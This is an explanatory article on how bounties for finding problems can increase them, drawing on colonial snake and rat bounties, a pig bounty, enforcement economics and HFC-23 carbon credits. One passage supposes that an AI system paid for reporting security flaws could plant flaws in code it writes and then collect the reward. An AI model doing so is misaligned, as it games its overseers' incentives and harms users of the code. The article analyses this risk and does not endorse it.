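# Perverse supply effects when rewards are paid for finding problems

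## How paying for problems found can produce more of them

A finding reward is a payment for each problem that someone reports and the payer accepts as real. Colonial governments offered such rewards for dead snakes and rats, and software companies now offer them to outsiders who report security flaws. The finder is the person, firm or AI system that reports the problem and collects the money. Finders earn more when there are more problems to find, so a reward can tempt them to create problems, leave existing ones in place, or report fake ones. Economists call an incentive that works against its designer's purpose a perverse incentive. It has a perverse supply effect when it increases the supply of what the payer wants to get rid of.

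A city that pays for rats wants fewer live rats in its sewers and, ultimately, less plague, but sellers can only hand over a token of each rat, such as a carcass or a tail. The city has to assume that each token represents a real rat, that the rat lived in the city, that it is now dead, and that it would still be alive there without the reward. Once the city pays for tails, people can make money by handing in tails for which any of these assumptions is false. In software, the token is a report, and the buyer wants a smaller stock of flaws, meaning all the flaws present at a given time, known or unknown.

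### The Delhi cobras

This problem is best known from a story about Delhi under British rule. In the version that finance professor Vikas Mehrotra told the podcast Freakonomics, an official who thought the city had too many cobras offered a bounty for them. Residents began to farm cobras and bring in the skins. When the administration noticed and cancelled the bounty, the farmers released the snakes they could no longer sell, and Delhi ended up with more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert named the pattern the "cobra effect" in a 2001 book, *Der Kobra-Effekt*.

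There is no good evidence that any of this happened. The Indian economist Bibek Debroy, writing in The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails*, had seen nothing to suggest that it did. The Friends of Snakes Society, a snake conservation group, searched colonial newspapers and government files for *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*. The files do record real bounties. In 1872 the Madras Presidency, a province of British India, began paying two annas for each venomous snake. People brought in 74 snakes in March 1872 and 425,057 in March 1873, and the bill for the year came to £15,728. In May 1873 the Madras government halved the rate and restricted it to cobras. A British newspaper, the *Morning Advertiser*, reported the cut and mentioned an allegation that people had been breeding cobras for the money, but doubted it because the scrubland seemed to hold an unlimited number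 of snakes.

The rumour then began to influence officials. In 1877 the government of Bombay declined to raise its own rates because doing so would "put a premium on breeding them", though it cited no case of breeding. Ten years later it asked the Bombay Natural History Society, whose secretary, H. M. Phipson, thought breeding "highly improbable" and had never known a cobra to breed in confinement. Phipson suspected that the rumour came from villagers picking up snake eggs and keeping them until they hatched, so as to claim the reward if the young proved venomous. In 1891 Joseph Fayrer, the senior medical authority at the India Office in London, also dismissed the idea, arguing that snakes took too long to reach full size for breeding to pay.

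The Friends of Snakes Society found no contemporary record of a breeding operation and no prosecution. The group is not a neutral source, since it wants people to stop using the term. The files it quotes also come mostly from Madras, Bombay and Bengal, so they cannot settle whether anyone bred snakes in Delhi. Fayrer's argument is weaker than it sounds, because Phipson's egg collectors evidently expected to be paid for hatchlings. Still, farms big enough to repopulate a capital with cobras ought to have left some trace. Breeding could explain the jump in the Madras totals from 74 snakes to 425,057, but so could word of the reward spreading through a province full of snakes.

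### Hanoi in 1902

The usual example with archival records is Hanoi under French rule. The American historian Michael Vann came across the case in 1995, when he called up a dossier on the "destruction of animals in the city" at the colonial archives in Aix-en-Provence, as he told Gilbert in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*. It held 100 to 120 printed sheets listing the number of rats killed each day in each district from the spring of 1902 to July.

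According to the background Vann pieced together, the French had rebuilt part of Hanoi with modern sewers. Brown rats arriving on ships and trains from China colonised the sewers and even climbed out of toilets in French villas. Plague was spreading from southern China at the time, and French researchers had recently tied it to rats and their fleas, so the city hired Vietnamese catchers to go into the sewers. The sheets begin with a few hundred kills a day. Vann read out some of the later figures for Freakonomics, including 7,442 for 19 May and 20,114 for 12 June. He told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* that the numbers then fell to a few thousand, a few hundred, a few dozen and, on the last sheet, none. Nothing in the dossier explains the rise or the fall.

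Vann got the rest of the story from other archival files, memoirs and medical records in France and Vietnam. The authorities offered anyone one cent per rat. They accepted the tail as proof because they did not want thousands of carcasses at city hall. Tails came in by the thousand. After about three months, officials began to see live rats without tails. A health official visiting a village just outside the city limits found people raising rats to harvest the tails, and the authorities also uncovered a network smuggling rats and other rodents into Hanoi from all over Tonkin, in northern Vietnam. They ended the reward and relied on harsher measures, such as quarantining the sick, burning their belongings and sometimes their homes, and seizing corpses. Vann reports that these measures worked better but that the population hated them.

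The daily totals are reliable, at least as a record of what clerks wrote down, but the order of events is less certain. In the Freakonomics account, and in Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*, hired catchers produced the huge totals of May and June, and the public reward came afterwards. In the conversation with Franceschini, the sewer workers refused the job and went on strike, and the reward for tails then brought in the hundreds of thousands. If the hired catchers came first, crews hauled the 20,114 rats of 12 June out of the sewers, and that total is not evidence of farming. Other details have changed in the retelling. Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* puts the peak at 20,112 on 21 June, and acknowledges that the paper trail is disorganised and incomplete.

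The accounts of tailless rats, farms and smuggling come from Vann's research, but in his interviews he doesn't say how many farms there were or what share of the tails came from them. Debroy writes that Hanoi had more rats when the scheme ended than when it began, which may be true, but nobody had counted the rats at either date. The closest support is Vann's remark to Saigoneer that the French were furious to find their spending was increasing the number of rats. Hanoi is therefore good evidence that people will breed a pest for a reward of one cent, but it gives little indication of how much they changed the total number of rats.

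### How finders respond

Hanoi's residents could earn their cent in several ways, and the same options recur wherever somebody pays for finding problems. The officials had honest search in mind, which meant finding a rat already in the sewers, killing it and bringing in its tail.

Planting means creating a real problem, alone or with an accomplice, in order to report it for pay. Hanoi's rat farms are a clear example. Bringing live rats into the city from the countryside also counts as planting, because it adds rats that Hanoi did not have before.

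Withholding means knowing of a real problem and delaying the report because waiting pays. Cutting off a rat's tail and letting the rat go comes close to this, but the catcher had already collected the reward for that rat by pretending to have killed it, and spared it so that it would breed. Phipson's egg collectors are a clearer case, because they waited for eggs to hatch when a venomous hatchling earned a reward and an egg did not. Phipson thought officials should encourage them, and he had a point, since the young hatched in the hands of someone with a reason to turn them in. Withholding does harm when the problem is left uncontained during the wait.

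A fabricated report describes a problem that does not exist. If a smuggler cut the tail off a rat in a distant province and sold it in Hanoi, the city paid for a Hanoi rat that did not exist. It also did so if the tails of "other rodents" passed for rats' tails.

Fort Benning, an American army base in Georgia, seems to have had the same problem a century later. In 2007 the base introduced a bounty of $40 per tail to control wild pigs, and Freakonomics later sent a producer to look into it. Rob Holtfreter, a wildlife researcher at Auburn University, had estimated that about 1,000 pigs lived there. Within a year and a half hunters had claimed more than 1,000 kills, yet Holtfreter's tracking and trapping data showed the population growing. Some claims placed 30 kills on a bare sandy hill where the army ran tanks. A local meat processor recalled callers asking for tails from slaughtered animals,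 and people had also approached a taxidermist's friend, who had a pig farm, to get tails. Piglets cost $5 or $10 each. The base's biologist had no record of cheating, and few people there thought it was widespread.

Cheating does not explain why the number of pigs went up, either. A drought had ended, and the base was giving hunters free cafeteria leftovers as bait, which fed far more pigs than the hunters shot. An increase in the problem during a bounty is therefore weak evidence of planting, unless someone has checked what else changed.

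Collusion also requires a maker, whoever produced the thing that contains the problem. The maker agrees to supply the problem, the finder agrees to report it, and they share the reward. Hanoi offers only a rough parallel, a farmer who raises rats and a neighbour who carries the tails to town, because sewer rats have no maker. In software, the developer is the maker, and can put a flaw in the code and tell a friend where to look.

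### Wasted money and a larger stock

These responses waste money and can also add to the problem, and it helps to calculate the two harms separately. Suppose a city pays a reward *w* for each of *h* honest finds, *p* planted rats that people kill and hand in, and *f* fabricated claims. Its bill is *w*(*h* + *p* + *f*), but only the *wh* spent on honest finds buys anything. If *n* is natural growth and *c* is the number of rats that farmers breed, the stock of rats changes by *n* + *c* − *h* − *p*. Fabricated claims raise the bill but don't change the stock. Bred rats add nothing to the stock if farmers kill them all. Otherwise they add *c* − *p*, the number still in cages.

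In an invented example, the city pays for 10,000 tails in one month: 6,000 from sewer rats, 3,000 from farmed rats and 1,000 from dead rats in other provinces. It has wasted 40% of its money. Farmers have also bred 8,000 rats and still hold 5,000 of them alive. Ignoring natural growth, the total number of rats has fallen by 1,000, whereas honest search alone would have cut it by 6,000. An official who counts only tails can't see this difference. The problem is worse if people cut off rats' tails and release them, because the city then records a kill for an animal that goes on breeding.

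The 5,000 farmed rats are mainly a waste of money while they stay caged, but that changes when the reward ends. On the last day of the scheme, a caged rat is worth a cent to its owner. The next morning it is worth nothing and still has to be fed. Opening the cage is easier than killing the rat, and the whole city shares the harm from one more rat. A sudden cancellation can therefore lead owners to release their animals, as in the cobra story, though Vann's interviews do not describe Hanoi's farmers doing this. Advance notice would give owners a reason to kill their animals and cash in the tails, but it would also bring one last surge of payments. A flaw planted in software needs no release because it is already in the product. Ending the reward just removes the planter's reason to disclose it, and the same holds for a flaw that a finder has been withholding.

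Paying for pests need not fail. Rio de Janeiro tried it a year after Hanoi, and *Towards a complex ecology* (Duarte da Silva, 2025) records the results. From September 1903 the health service under Oswaldo Cruz bought dead rats from residents, while also fumigating sewers with sulphur, disinfecting houses and pressing landlords to rat-proof their buildings. By 1909 the campaign had destroyed 2,479,782 rats and rat-proofed 25,090 houses. Plague cases in the city fell from 792 in 1903 to 40 in 1909, and deaths from 360 to 15. Those figures cannot show how much the purchases contributed, or rule out that some sellers raised their own rats. But Rio could judge its campaign by plague cases, which were what it aimed to reduce, and a reward that loses some money to cheats may be worth paying if it also brings in enough honest finds. The number of cheats depends largely on whether planting problems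 takes less money and effort than searching for them.

The same question now arises for AI. Developers worry that a system may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals they did not intend, and some AI safety researchers propose paying such systems to cooperate. Paying for confessions is difficult because nobody can check a bare one. A system that says it is misaligned may be right, mistaken, or just giving the answer that earns the reward. A security flaw is easier to verify, because an engineer can follow the report and see whether the attack works. This is the reason for the proposal to pay AI systems for flaws that people can check, much as companies already use bug bounties to pay outsiders who find security flaws in their software. Reproducing an attack proves that the flaw is real but doesn't show how it got there, and an AI system that also writes the code could introduce flaws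 and then collect the reward for reporting them.

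## When creating a flaw pays better than looking for one

A small model shows when someone who can put flaws into a product earns more by planting them than by searching for real ones.

The reward is *b*. Finding a real flaw costs the finder *s*, including the hours spent on searches that turn up nothing. Planting a flaw costs *c*, which now stands for a sum of money instead of a number of rats. The tracing probability *d* is the chance that the payer recognises a planted flaw as planted and links it to the finder. A finder who is caught loses the reward and pays a penalty *F*.

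An honest find earns *b* − *s*. A planter spends *c* whatever happens, keeps *b* with probability 1 − *d*, and pays *F* with probability *d*. On average, planting earns

(1 − *d*)*b* − *dF* − *c* = *b* − *c* − *d*(*b* + *F*).

This is more than *b* − *s* when

*s* − *c* > *d*(*b* + *F*).

The left side is what a planter saves by not having to search, and the right side is the expected cost of getting caught. A finder can also do nothing and earn zero, so planting is only worthwhile if it also satisfies

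*b* − *c* > *d*(*b* + *F*).

If the reward is 1,000, searching costs 400 and planting costs 50, a finder earns 600 by searching. If a traced planter loses only the reward, so that *F* is zero, planting earns 950 − 1,000*d*, and searching pays better only if the tracing probability *d* exceeds 35%. With a penalty of 9,000, planting earns 950 − 10,000*d*, and the threshold falls to 3.5%. A company that traces one planted flaw in twenty would therefore deter this finder with the penalty but fall far short of doing so without it.

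A bigger reward can make planting less tempting to a finder who has time for only one report. With no penalty, doubling *b* to 2,000 cuts that finder's threshold from 35% to 17.5%, because honest and dishonest finders both gain the extra 1,000 but only the dishonest one risks losing it. A finder with time to search and plant will do both whenever planting is profitable. Doubling the reward raises that finder's threshold from 95% to 97.5%. Since planting a flaw may take only minutes, the second case is probably more realistic for finders with access to the code.

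### What happens as real flaws run out

Finding flaws gets harder as a reward programme goes on. *The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974) compares people who hunt offenders for pay to firms fishing on a lake, where the same effort brings in a bigger catch when there are more fish. In a bug bounty, early finders take the flaws that are easy to spot, so later ones have to work harder for each report, while planting a flaw takes about as much effort as before.

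With the reward still at 1,000 and the planting cost at 50, the tracing probability needed to deter a finder with time for one report changes as follows:

| Cost of finding a real flaw | Needed with no penalty | Needed with a penalty of 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 400 | 35% | 3.5% |
| 700 | 65% | 6.5% |
| Above 1,000 | 95% | 9.5% |

In the last row, honest search loses money, so the finder's alternative to planting is doing nothing. The threshold stops rising there because further increases in the cost of searching don't affect a finder who has already given up. A programme that has cleaned up most of a product therefore needs much better tracing than it did in its first month, or a much larger penalty.

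The share of reports that describe planted flaws also grows over time, even if nobody new starts to cheat. Suppose a company receives 200 honest reports and 5 reports of planted flaws in its first year, so about 2% of its rewards go to planters. Three years later, it receives 10 honest reports and 5 from the same planters, who now collect a third of the rewards. An investigator with limited time should probably spend more of it on late reports than on early ones.

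Two things work against this trend. Developers keep adding code, which brings new real flaws that are easy to find. A planted flaw may also be easier to trace in a product that many people have already searched, because the company has reason to ask when a flaw they all missed appeared. The model treats *d* as fixed, but *d* could rise with *s*. The company can also lower its price as reports come in, though that drives away honest finders too.

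### From wasted money to more flaws

If finders plant and report 100 flaws and the company fixes them all, it has spent 100,000 to undo damage its own programme caused. The product ends up as safe as it was before, but attackers could have used the planted flaws in the weeks before they were fixed. Some of the planters might otherwise have searched for real flaws, and if so, the company also misses the ones they would have found.

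The stock of flaws grows if some of the 100 never get fixed. A planter may lose track of one, the company may close the programme or botch a repair, or an attacker may find a flaw before it is reported. Planters may also become too afraid of being caught to report. Once a flaw is in the product, its planting cost is spent, and reporting it pays only if *b* exceeds *d*(*b* + *F*). With a penalty of 9,000, that means a tracing probability below 10%. If the company suddenly improves its tracing from 5% to 15%, people stop planting new flaws, but those who have already planted some now do better to keep quiet, so those flaws stay in the product.

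A finder will create a problem for the reward only if three conditions hold. First, the finder must be able to create it. A reward for spotting asteroids could produce false sightings but not more asteroids. Second, the finder must have some chance of escaping detection, because planting with certain detection earns −*c* − *F*. Third, the reward must exceed the cost of creating the problem. Fayrer objected to the snake-breeding rumour on this last point, arguing that cobras grew too slowly for breeding them to be profitable. Hanoi's rats met all three conditions, since they breed fast and a tail doesn't show where the rat lived.

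### Bonds and the pay of enforcers

Economists first analysed these incentives in policing. An officer who catches an offender can report the offence or take a bribe to ignore it, and the offender will pay anything up to the fine. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, asked how to pay officers so that they stay honest.

One of Becker and Stigler's answers was to give officers something to lose. *Corruption Lecture*, a set of MIT teaching slides by Olken, models the choice using the officer's wage, the wage available elsewhere, the size of the bribe and the chance of detection. An officer who takes the bribe and escapes detection keeps both the job and the money, while one who gets caught is left with only the wage available elsewhere. If the bribe is 1,000 and the chance of detection is 10%, the job must pay 9,000 more than the officer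 could earn elsewhere before honesty pays. Because that is expensive, Becker and Stigler also considered bonds, which recruits would pay on joining and forfeit if caught.

A company often knows little about the people who send it reports and may have no practical way to fine them, but it can raise *F* by requiring a bond. If it can trace 5% of planted flaws, a bond of 6,000 deters the finder in the example while a real flaw still costs 400 to find. Once finding a real flaw costs more than the reward, the bond has to be 18,000, which few honest people would deposit for the chance to earn 1,000.

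Employers can imitate a bond by paying staff less at first and more later, so that anyone they dismiss forfeits the later pay. Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, showed that this is not a perfect substitute for a bond posted up front. The intuition is that someone in the first month of a job has built up almost nothing to forfeit, as has someone sending in a first bug report.

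Dickens, Katz, Lang and Summers, in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, noted that huge penalties ought to make detection almost unnecessary, yet firms spend heavily on catching dishonest employees. In the model, a penalty of 99,000 would lower the 35% threshold to 0.35%. The most plausible reasons they found for firms not relying on such penalties were that the law restricts penalty clauses in contracts and that harsh punishments damage morale. A company running a bug bounty would probably face both obstacles, and it could lose honest finders who fear a false accusation.

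### Enforcers who make their own cases

Becker and Stigler also proposed turning enforcement over to private firms. A firm that caught and convicted an offender would keep the whole fine, and a firm that lost in court would pay the defendant's legal costs. A firm that keeps the fine has no reason to accept a smaller bribe. But this scheme rewards firms for finding crimes, so they earn more when there are more crimes to find.

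Landes and Posner replied in a working paper, which the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1975. They pointed out that bounties for dangerous animals had worked in much the same way, and that people had raised coyotes for the money or passed off a dog's ear as a coyote's. A private enforcer could increase the supply of offenders by inventing an offence, framing an innocent person for a real offence, or talking someone into a crime and then prosecuting it. An enforcer who knew that a crime was coming could also let it happen, since the completed crime would carry a higher fine than the attempt. Inventing an offence is a fabricated report, and provoking one comes close to planting. Standing by resembles withholding but is worse, because the enforcer could have prevented the harm.

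Landes and Posner accepted that such abuses would occur under private enforcement but saw no good reason to expect more of them than under public enforcement. They thought framing people would normally be a poor investment, because a true claim is generally easier to prove than a false one. Defendants could plead entrapment if the enforcer had induced the crime. An enforcer who waited might lose the case to a rival. Salaried police had also committed these abuses, and courts had developed rules to stop them.

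These safeguards work poorly for software. Most of them depend on a defendant who has every reason to fight the charge, but a planted flaw has no defendant. The report is true and the attack works. Nobody argues that the finder caused the problem unless the company pays someone to investigate. Only the threat from rivals remains, and it mainly discourages delay. Another finder may claim the reward if the planter waits too long, but probably won't if the planter reports the flaw a day after creating it.

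Friedman (1995), in *Making Sense of English Law Enforcement in the Eighteenth Century*, added a partial defence of entrapment. Even if an enforcer provokes a crime that would not otherwise have happened, the practice might reduce crime overall by making criminals less willing to trust their confederates. Friedman offered this as a possibility that critics had missed, not as a measured effect. The argument also does not apply to someone who plants a flaw alone, because they have no confederate to distrust.

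Landes and Posner also noticed that offenders could collect the reward themselves. In their example, a thief takes property worth $10, faces a 1% chance of conviction and would pay a fine of $1,000. The expected fine is $10 per theft, which cancels the gain. But if enforcers keep the fine, a thief who expects to be caught can confess first and collect their own $1,000. Even if the thief has to return the stolen $10, the expected punishment falls from $10 per theft to 10 cents. The law could bar offenders from claiming the reward, but a thief could hire someone else to turn them in. Similarly, a developer who is barred from their employer's bug bounty could have someone else report the bug.

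They considered another scheme, in which an enforcer pays someone to commit a crime, secures the conviction and splits the bounty. This works only if the penalty is smaller than the reward, which they thought a sensible legal system would normally prevent. In software, the penalty is usually smaller, because developers rarely pay anything for the bugs they introduce.

Most of *The Private Enforcement of Law* sets these schemes aside. Its main model assumes that, apart from fabrication, enforcement firms "are not free to produce offenders". Under that assumption, the danger is too much enforcement. A state can save on policing by catching few offenders and fining them heavily. But if private enforcers keep the fines, the large sums attract more of them, and they spend the resources the state meant to save.

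*Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines* (Polinsky, 1979) showed that private enforcement can instead deter too little when an offence does great harm. The state may then want to deter nearly everyone, but people who don't offend don't pay fines. Private enforcers have to cover their costs from fines, so they deter fewer people than the state wants, whereas a public agency can run at a loss. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* gives a further reason to expect this from a single private enforcer, who can foresee that strong deterrence will reduce the income from detections.

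Flaws can't be deterred as offenders can, but fixing them also reduces the finder's income. A finder who lives on rewards per flaw has no financial interest in a product without flaws. When the remaining flaws cost more to find than the rewards are worth, honest finders leave, but dishonest ones can create new flaws to report.

### How high a reward can go

The planting condition has a close relative in the law enforcement literature. Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, studied enforcers who receive a reward for each offender they report and can frame innocent people to get it. They assumed that framing takes no effort, which amounts to setting *c* at zero. The condition for planting to beat doing nothing then becomes

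*b* > *dF*/(1 − *d*),

and this is the condition they derived for framing to pay. In their main numerical example, the state detects 6% of framings and fines the enforcer $10,000. Any reward above $638 makes framing profitable.

Low rewards, however, encourage bribery. An enforcer who gets only $638 for reporting an offender will take a larger bribe to stay silent, and in the same example it would take a reward of $8,000 to stop that. Given the costs in the example, the best policy is to pay $638 and tolerate the bribes. When Polinsky and Shavell assumed that framing opportunities were rarer and that enforcers had less bargaining power over bribes, the best reward rose to $9,600. That reward stopped bribery, but it also let enforcers credibly threaten to frame innocent people and extort money from them.

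Software companies face a similar choice, because a finder can often sell a flaw to an attacker instead of reporting it. A reward low enough to make planting unprofitable may be too low to compete with that sale. Raising *d* or *F* allows a higher reward without making planting profitable. In the no-effort case, a company that traces 20% of planted flaws and can impose a $10,000 penalty could pay up to $2,500.

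### What the arithmetic leaves out

All of these models assume that people care only about money, but the pig bounty at Fort Benning suggests that this assumption can be far off. If the only cost was the purchase price and there was no penalty, someone who bought piglets at $10 to claim $40 a tail would have made money unless the army caught more than 75% of the fraud. The army's detection rate seems to have been far lower. By this arithmetic, nearly every hunter should have been buying piglets, yet few people there thought that cheating was common. Most hunters may have been honest, or enjoyed hunting, or felt that a few dollars weren't worth the embarrassment. The planting condition can therefore show when cheating would be profitable but not how many people will cheat, and that number may be low when the reward is small.

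Attitudes to risk also affect the choice between searching and planting. Polinsky and Shavell noted that people who dislike risk are easier to deter, because even a small chance of a large fine worries them. But honest search is risky too. A search cost of 400 might mean spending 40 on each of ten attempts, on average, before one succeeds. A cautious finder might therefore prefer planting, especially if the penalty is small, because it reliably produces something to report.

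The chance of getting caught rises with each flaw planted. If each flaw has a 3.5% chance of being traced to the planter, someone who plants twenty has about an even chance of getting caught at least once. If the company then reopens the earlier claims, the planter could lose all twenty rewards. Whether the company reopens them depends on its rules for taking money back. The model covers only a single flaw, so it leaves out these effects of repetition.

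Reputation can take the place of a fine. Suppose the company bans anyone it catches, and a finder expects to find fifteen more real flaws at a profit of 600 each. The ban would cost that finder 9,000 in future earnings, so a tracing probability of 3.5% is enough to deter planting a flaw, even if the company can't collect any penalty. This protection is strongest at the start of a programme, when honest work is plentiful. Once real flaws cost more to find than they pay, a banned finder loses no honest earnings from that company. Unless other companies hear of the ban, *F* falls to zero and the threshold rises from 3.5% to 95%.

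## Waste gas and guns produced in order to be paid for

Chemical factories that earned carbon credits had to report what they produced and destroyed. Their reports are the best available measurements of people producing a problem to collect a reward for removing it. At Fort Benning, by contrast, nobody recorded where each pig's tail came from.

The factories make HCFC-22, a gas used in refrigerators and air conditioners and as a raw material for some plastics. Producing a tonne of it also creates roughly 15 to 40 kilograms of HFC-23, an unwanted by-product. Under the accounting rules of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a tonne of HFC-23 counts as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Factories that face no rules or incentives usually release it into the air. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a UN scheme under the treaty, rewarded factories in developing countries for burning it,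 with one credit for every tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent they kept out of the atmosphere. Buyers in richer countries could use each credit to emit a tonne more than their own limits allowed.

Producing extra HFC-23 to burn it is a form of planting. Unlike farming rats and then killing them, it adds to the problem even if the factory burns all of the extra gas, because each tonne burned earns credits that let somebody else emit 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

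### What the waste was worth

Host governments' approval letters mentioned prices of $6.50 to $11 a credit, according to *Approaches for AM0001*, a paper by the CDM Methodologies Panel, the experts who advised on the crediting rules. At $7 a credit, burning one tonne of HFC-23 earned $81,900. The running cost was about $936 a tonne, or 8 cents a credit, by the estimate in *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), a submission from the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, then called CDM Watch. A new incinerator cost about $8 million, which a factory could recover by burning 100 tonnes of HFC-23. A factory that makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year with 3% waste produces that much HFC-23 in four months.

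The waste could be worth more than the product. With 3% waste, each tonne of HCFC-22 brought in 351 credits, worth $2,457. In 2008 the Chinese price of HCFC-22 fell to 8,000 yuan a tonne, roughly $1,150. According to *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016), China, which had most of the factories, taxed the credit revenue at 65%. The remaining $860 could still let a factory sell HCFC-22 at a loss and make a profit overall.

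A factory could get more waste by making more HCFC-22 or by running the process less efficiently. Raising the waste ratio from 2% to 3% added 117 credits per tonne of HCFC-22, worth $819 before tax. The wasted raw materials cost money, but factories that could earn these credits had little reason to reduce the waste.

### Three limits on the credits

The CDM's advisers discussed this danger early on, and the rules came to include three limits, which the CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001 “Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams”* describes. Only factories that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004 could join, so nobody could build a new one for the credits. A factory could claim credits only on HCFC-22 output up to its highest annual total from those years. The waste ratio it could claim was its lowest annual ratio from the same period, capped at 3%.

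Suppose a factory's highest annual output was 10,000 tonnes and its lowest waste ratio was 2.6%. It could claim for up to 260 tonnes of HFC-23 a year, or about 3 million credits. Each extra kilogram of waste earned money only within those limits, so a manager interested only in profit would run the factory up to them and no further.

*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) analysed data from registered projects and found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. Total HCFC-22 production also seemed to depend mainly on the CDM's rules. Carbon Market Watch's submission gives figures for individual factories from 163 monitoring reports. Between 2000 and 2004, their annual waste ratios ranged from 1.64% to 5.44%, and most factories' ratios varied considerably. Once they could earn credits, eleven factories held their ratios at or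 just above their ceilings.

The strongest evidence comes from two factories, one in China and one in Mexico, that used up a year's allowance early and then ran for a whole reporting period without earning credits. Both produced much less waste per tonne during that period. The Chinese factory, at Changshu, averaged a waste ratio of 1.1% over the five months from December 2008, below the 1.64% ceiling set by the rules. To reach that ceiling when credits were available, it had to make about 50% more waste per tonne. The Methodologies Panel pointed out that waste ratios also vary with how hard a factory runs and the age of its catalyst, but Changshu was making a normal amount of HCFC-22 at the time. Two factories are a small sample, but comparing each with itself rules out differences in design between factories.

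Output also followed the crediting calendar. One factory made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its limit, then cut back or shut down, and started again on 1 May, the first day of its next crediting year. The panel found that twelve factories stopped at the limit, six went past it and two stayed below it. The stoppages alone don't prove that factories made more over the year than they would have without credits, since a sensible manager would schedule maintenance for the weeks when production earned least. But a factory with plenty of customers would have had a reason to keep producing.

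The two that stayed below the limit could have earned more by raising production. Carbon Market Watch suggested that their managers either hadn't noticed the incentive or didn't want to act on it.

### What the critics may have missed

Eco-Business' *W.Bank defends controversial HFC carbon-cut plants* reported that the World Bank, which had invested in some of the projects, called the campaigners' analysis "narrow and simplistic" and said it ignored operating conditions and technical capacity. Inside Climate News' *World Bank Caught in Controversy Over Suspect Carbon Credits* reported that the bank also attributed the growth in waste to rising demand for HCFC-22. Rising demand doesn't explain why the waste ratio at Changshu fell when the credits stopped, though it could explain higher production. The CDM's board blocked credits for several factories and asked five of them for ten years of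 data.

The Methodologies Panel agreed with part of the criticism. It thought factories might have produced less without the credits, and that their extra output might have displaced production at newer, cleaner factories. It also noted that some factories burned more HFC-23 than they could earn credits for, and that at least part of this reduction in emissions would not have happened without the scheme.

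To weigh the two effects, Munnings and colleagues compared the credits for twelve projects in China and Mexico from 2006 to 2013 with three projections of what the factories would have emitted without the scheme. In the middle projection, the factories received credits for 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 that they would not have emitted without the scheme, and destroyed 5,941 tonnes without credit. These amounts almost cancel out, and they concluded that the projects probably had little net effect on emissions once buyers had used the credits.

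That result depends heavily on the projection. The low projection gives a net increase in emissions equivalent to 7,977 tonnes of HFC-23, while the high one gives a net decrease of 34,000 tonnes. The middle projection also starts from each factory's emissions in 2002 and adds growth, which leaves little room for factories to become cleaner, as Changshu evidently could. Still, although some of the credits paid for waste that factories need not have produced, the scheme also got factories to burn a great deal of gas they would otherwise have released.

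### Russian factories without the limits

Russia provides a test of what happens without the limits. Its factories earned credits under Joint Implementation, a related scheme for countries with their own Kyoto targets, in which governments could approve projects with much less international oversight. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied three projects at two chemical works, in the Kirov region and in Perm. Both made HCFC-22 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), a gas used in electrical equipment and counted as 23,900 times its weight in carbon dioxide. Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) summarise the results in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*

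Two of the projects began with the CDM's limits but dropped them in June 2011 and recalculated their credits back to January 2010. Credits were selling for more than €10 at the time. The reports show production of both waste gases jumping in the second quarter of 2011 to levels that neither plant had reached before. The third project, for SF6 at Perm, never had limits, and waste there also rose well above earlier levels once the project began. Most of the increase came from more waste per tonne of product, which higher demand would not explain.

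Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the works received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66–79% of all credits issued for the periods without limits. The exact share is uncertain because some monitoring reports are missing and others contain impossible figures, such as more HFC-23 burned than produced. Kollmuss acknowledged they could not prove fraud, and Michael Yulkin of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre rejected the finding, according to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*. But a technical fault is unlikely to explain why waste rose at all four production units just when more waste began to earn more credits. The CDM's limits gave factories a target to produce up to, but the Russian results suggest that the limits also prevented much larger abuse.

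### Lower ceilings and a ban

In 2011 the CDM's advisers proposed calculating the output limit from a factory's average past production instead of its maximum, and lowering the ceiling on the waste ratio to 1.4% or 1%. CDM Watch (2011) wanted 0.2%. At $7 a credit, the proposals compare as follows:

| Ceiling on the waste ratio | Credits per tonne of HCFC-22 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 351 | $2,457 |
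| 1.4% | 164 | $1,147 |
| 1% | 117 | $819 |
| 0.2% | 23 | $164 |

A factory with an incinerator and 3% waste spends about $28 to burn the HFC-23 from each tonne of HCFC-22, so the credits allowed under even the lowest ceiling would cover that cost several times over. A 1% ceiling would also remove the reward for running the process badly, because factories can't get waste below 1% just by adjusting the process. All would already reach the ceiling, so extra waste would earn nothing. They could still profit by making more HCFC-22, which is why CDM Watch thought 1% too generous.

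The board chose 1%. The panel then had to work out an exception that would let factories claim 1.2% if they also burned HFC-23 from production lines outside the scheme. The panel realised that a factory might build a new line, or run an existing one wastefully, just to qualify. To prevent this, it proposed requiring that the line already exist and be large enough to produce plenty of waste anyway.

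The new rule cut credits by about two-thirds, but only for factories renewing their place in the scheme. Crediting periods lasted seven or ten years, and existing ones continued on the old terms. The Environmental Investigation Agency, another campaign group, complained about this in a PR Newswire release, *Massive climate subsidies to super greenhouse gas industry to continue*. It added that the board had just renewed a project in Ulsan, South Korea, under the old rules, with the renewal backdated to January 2010 and worth up to 4.3 million credits.

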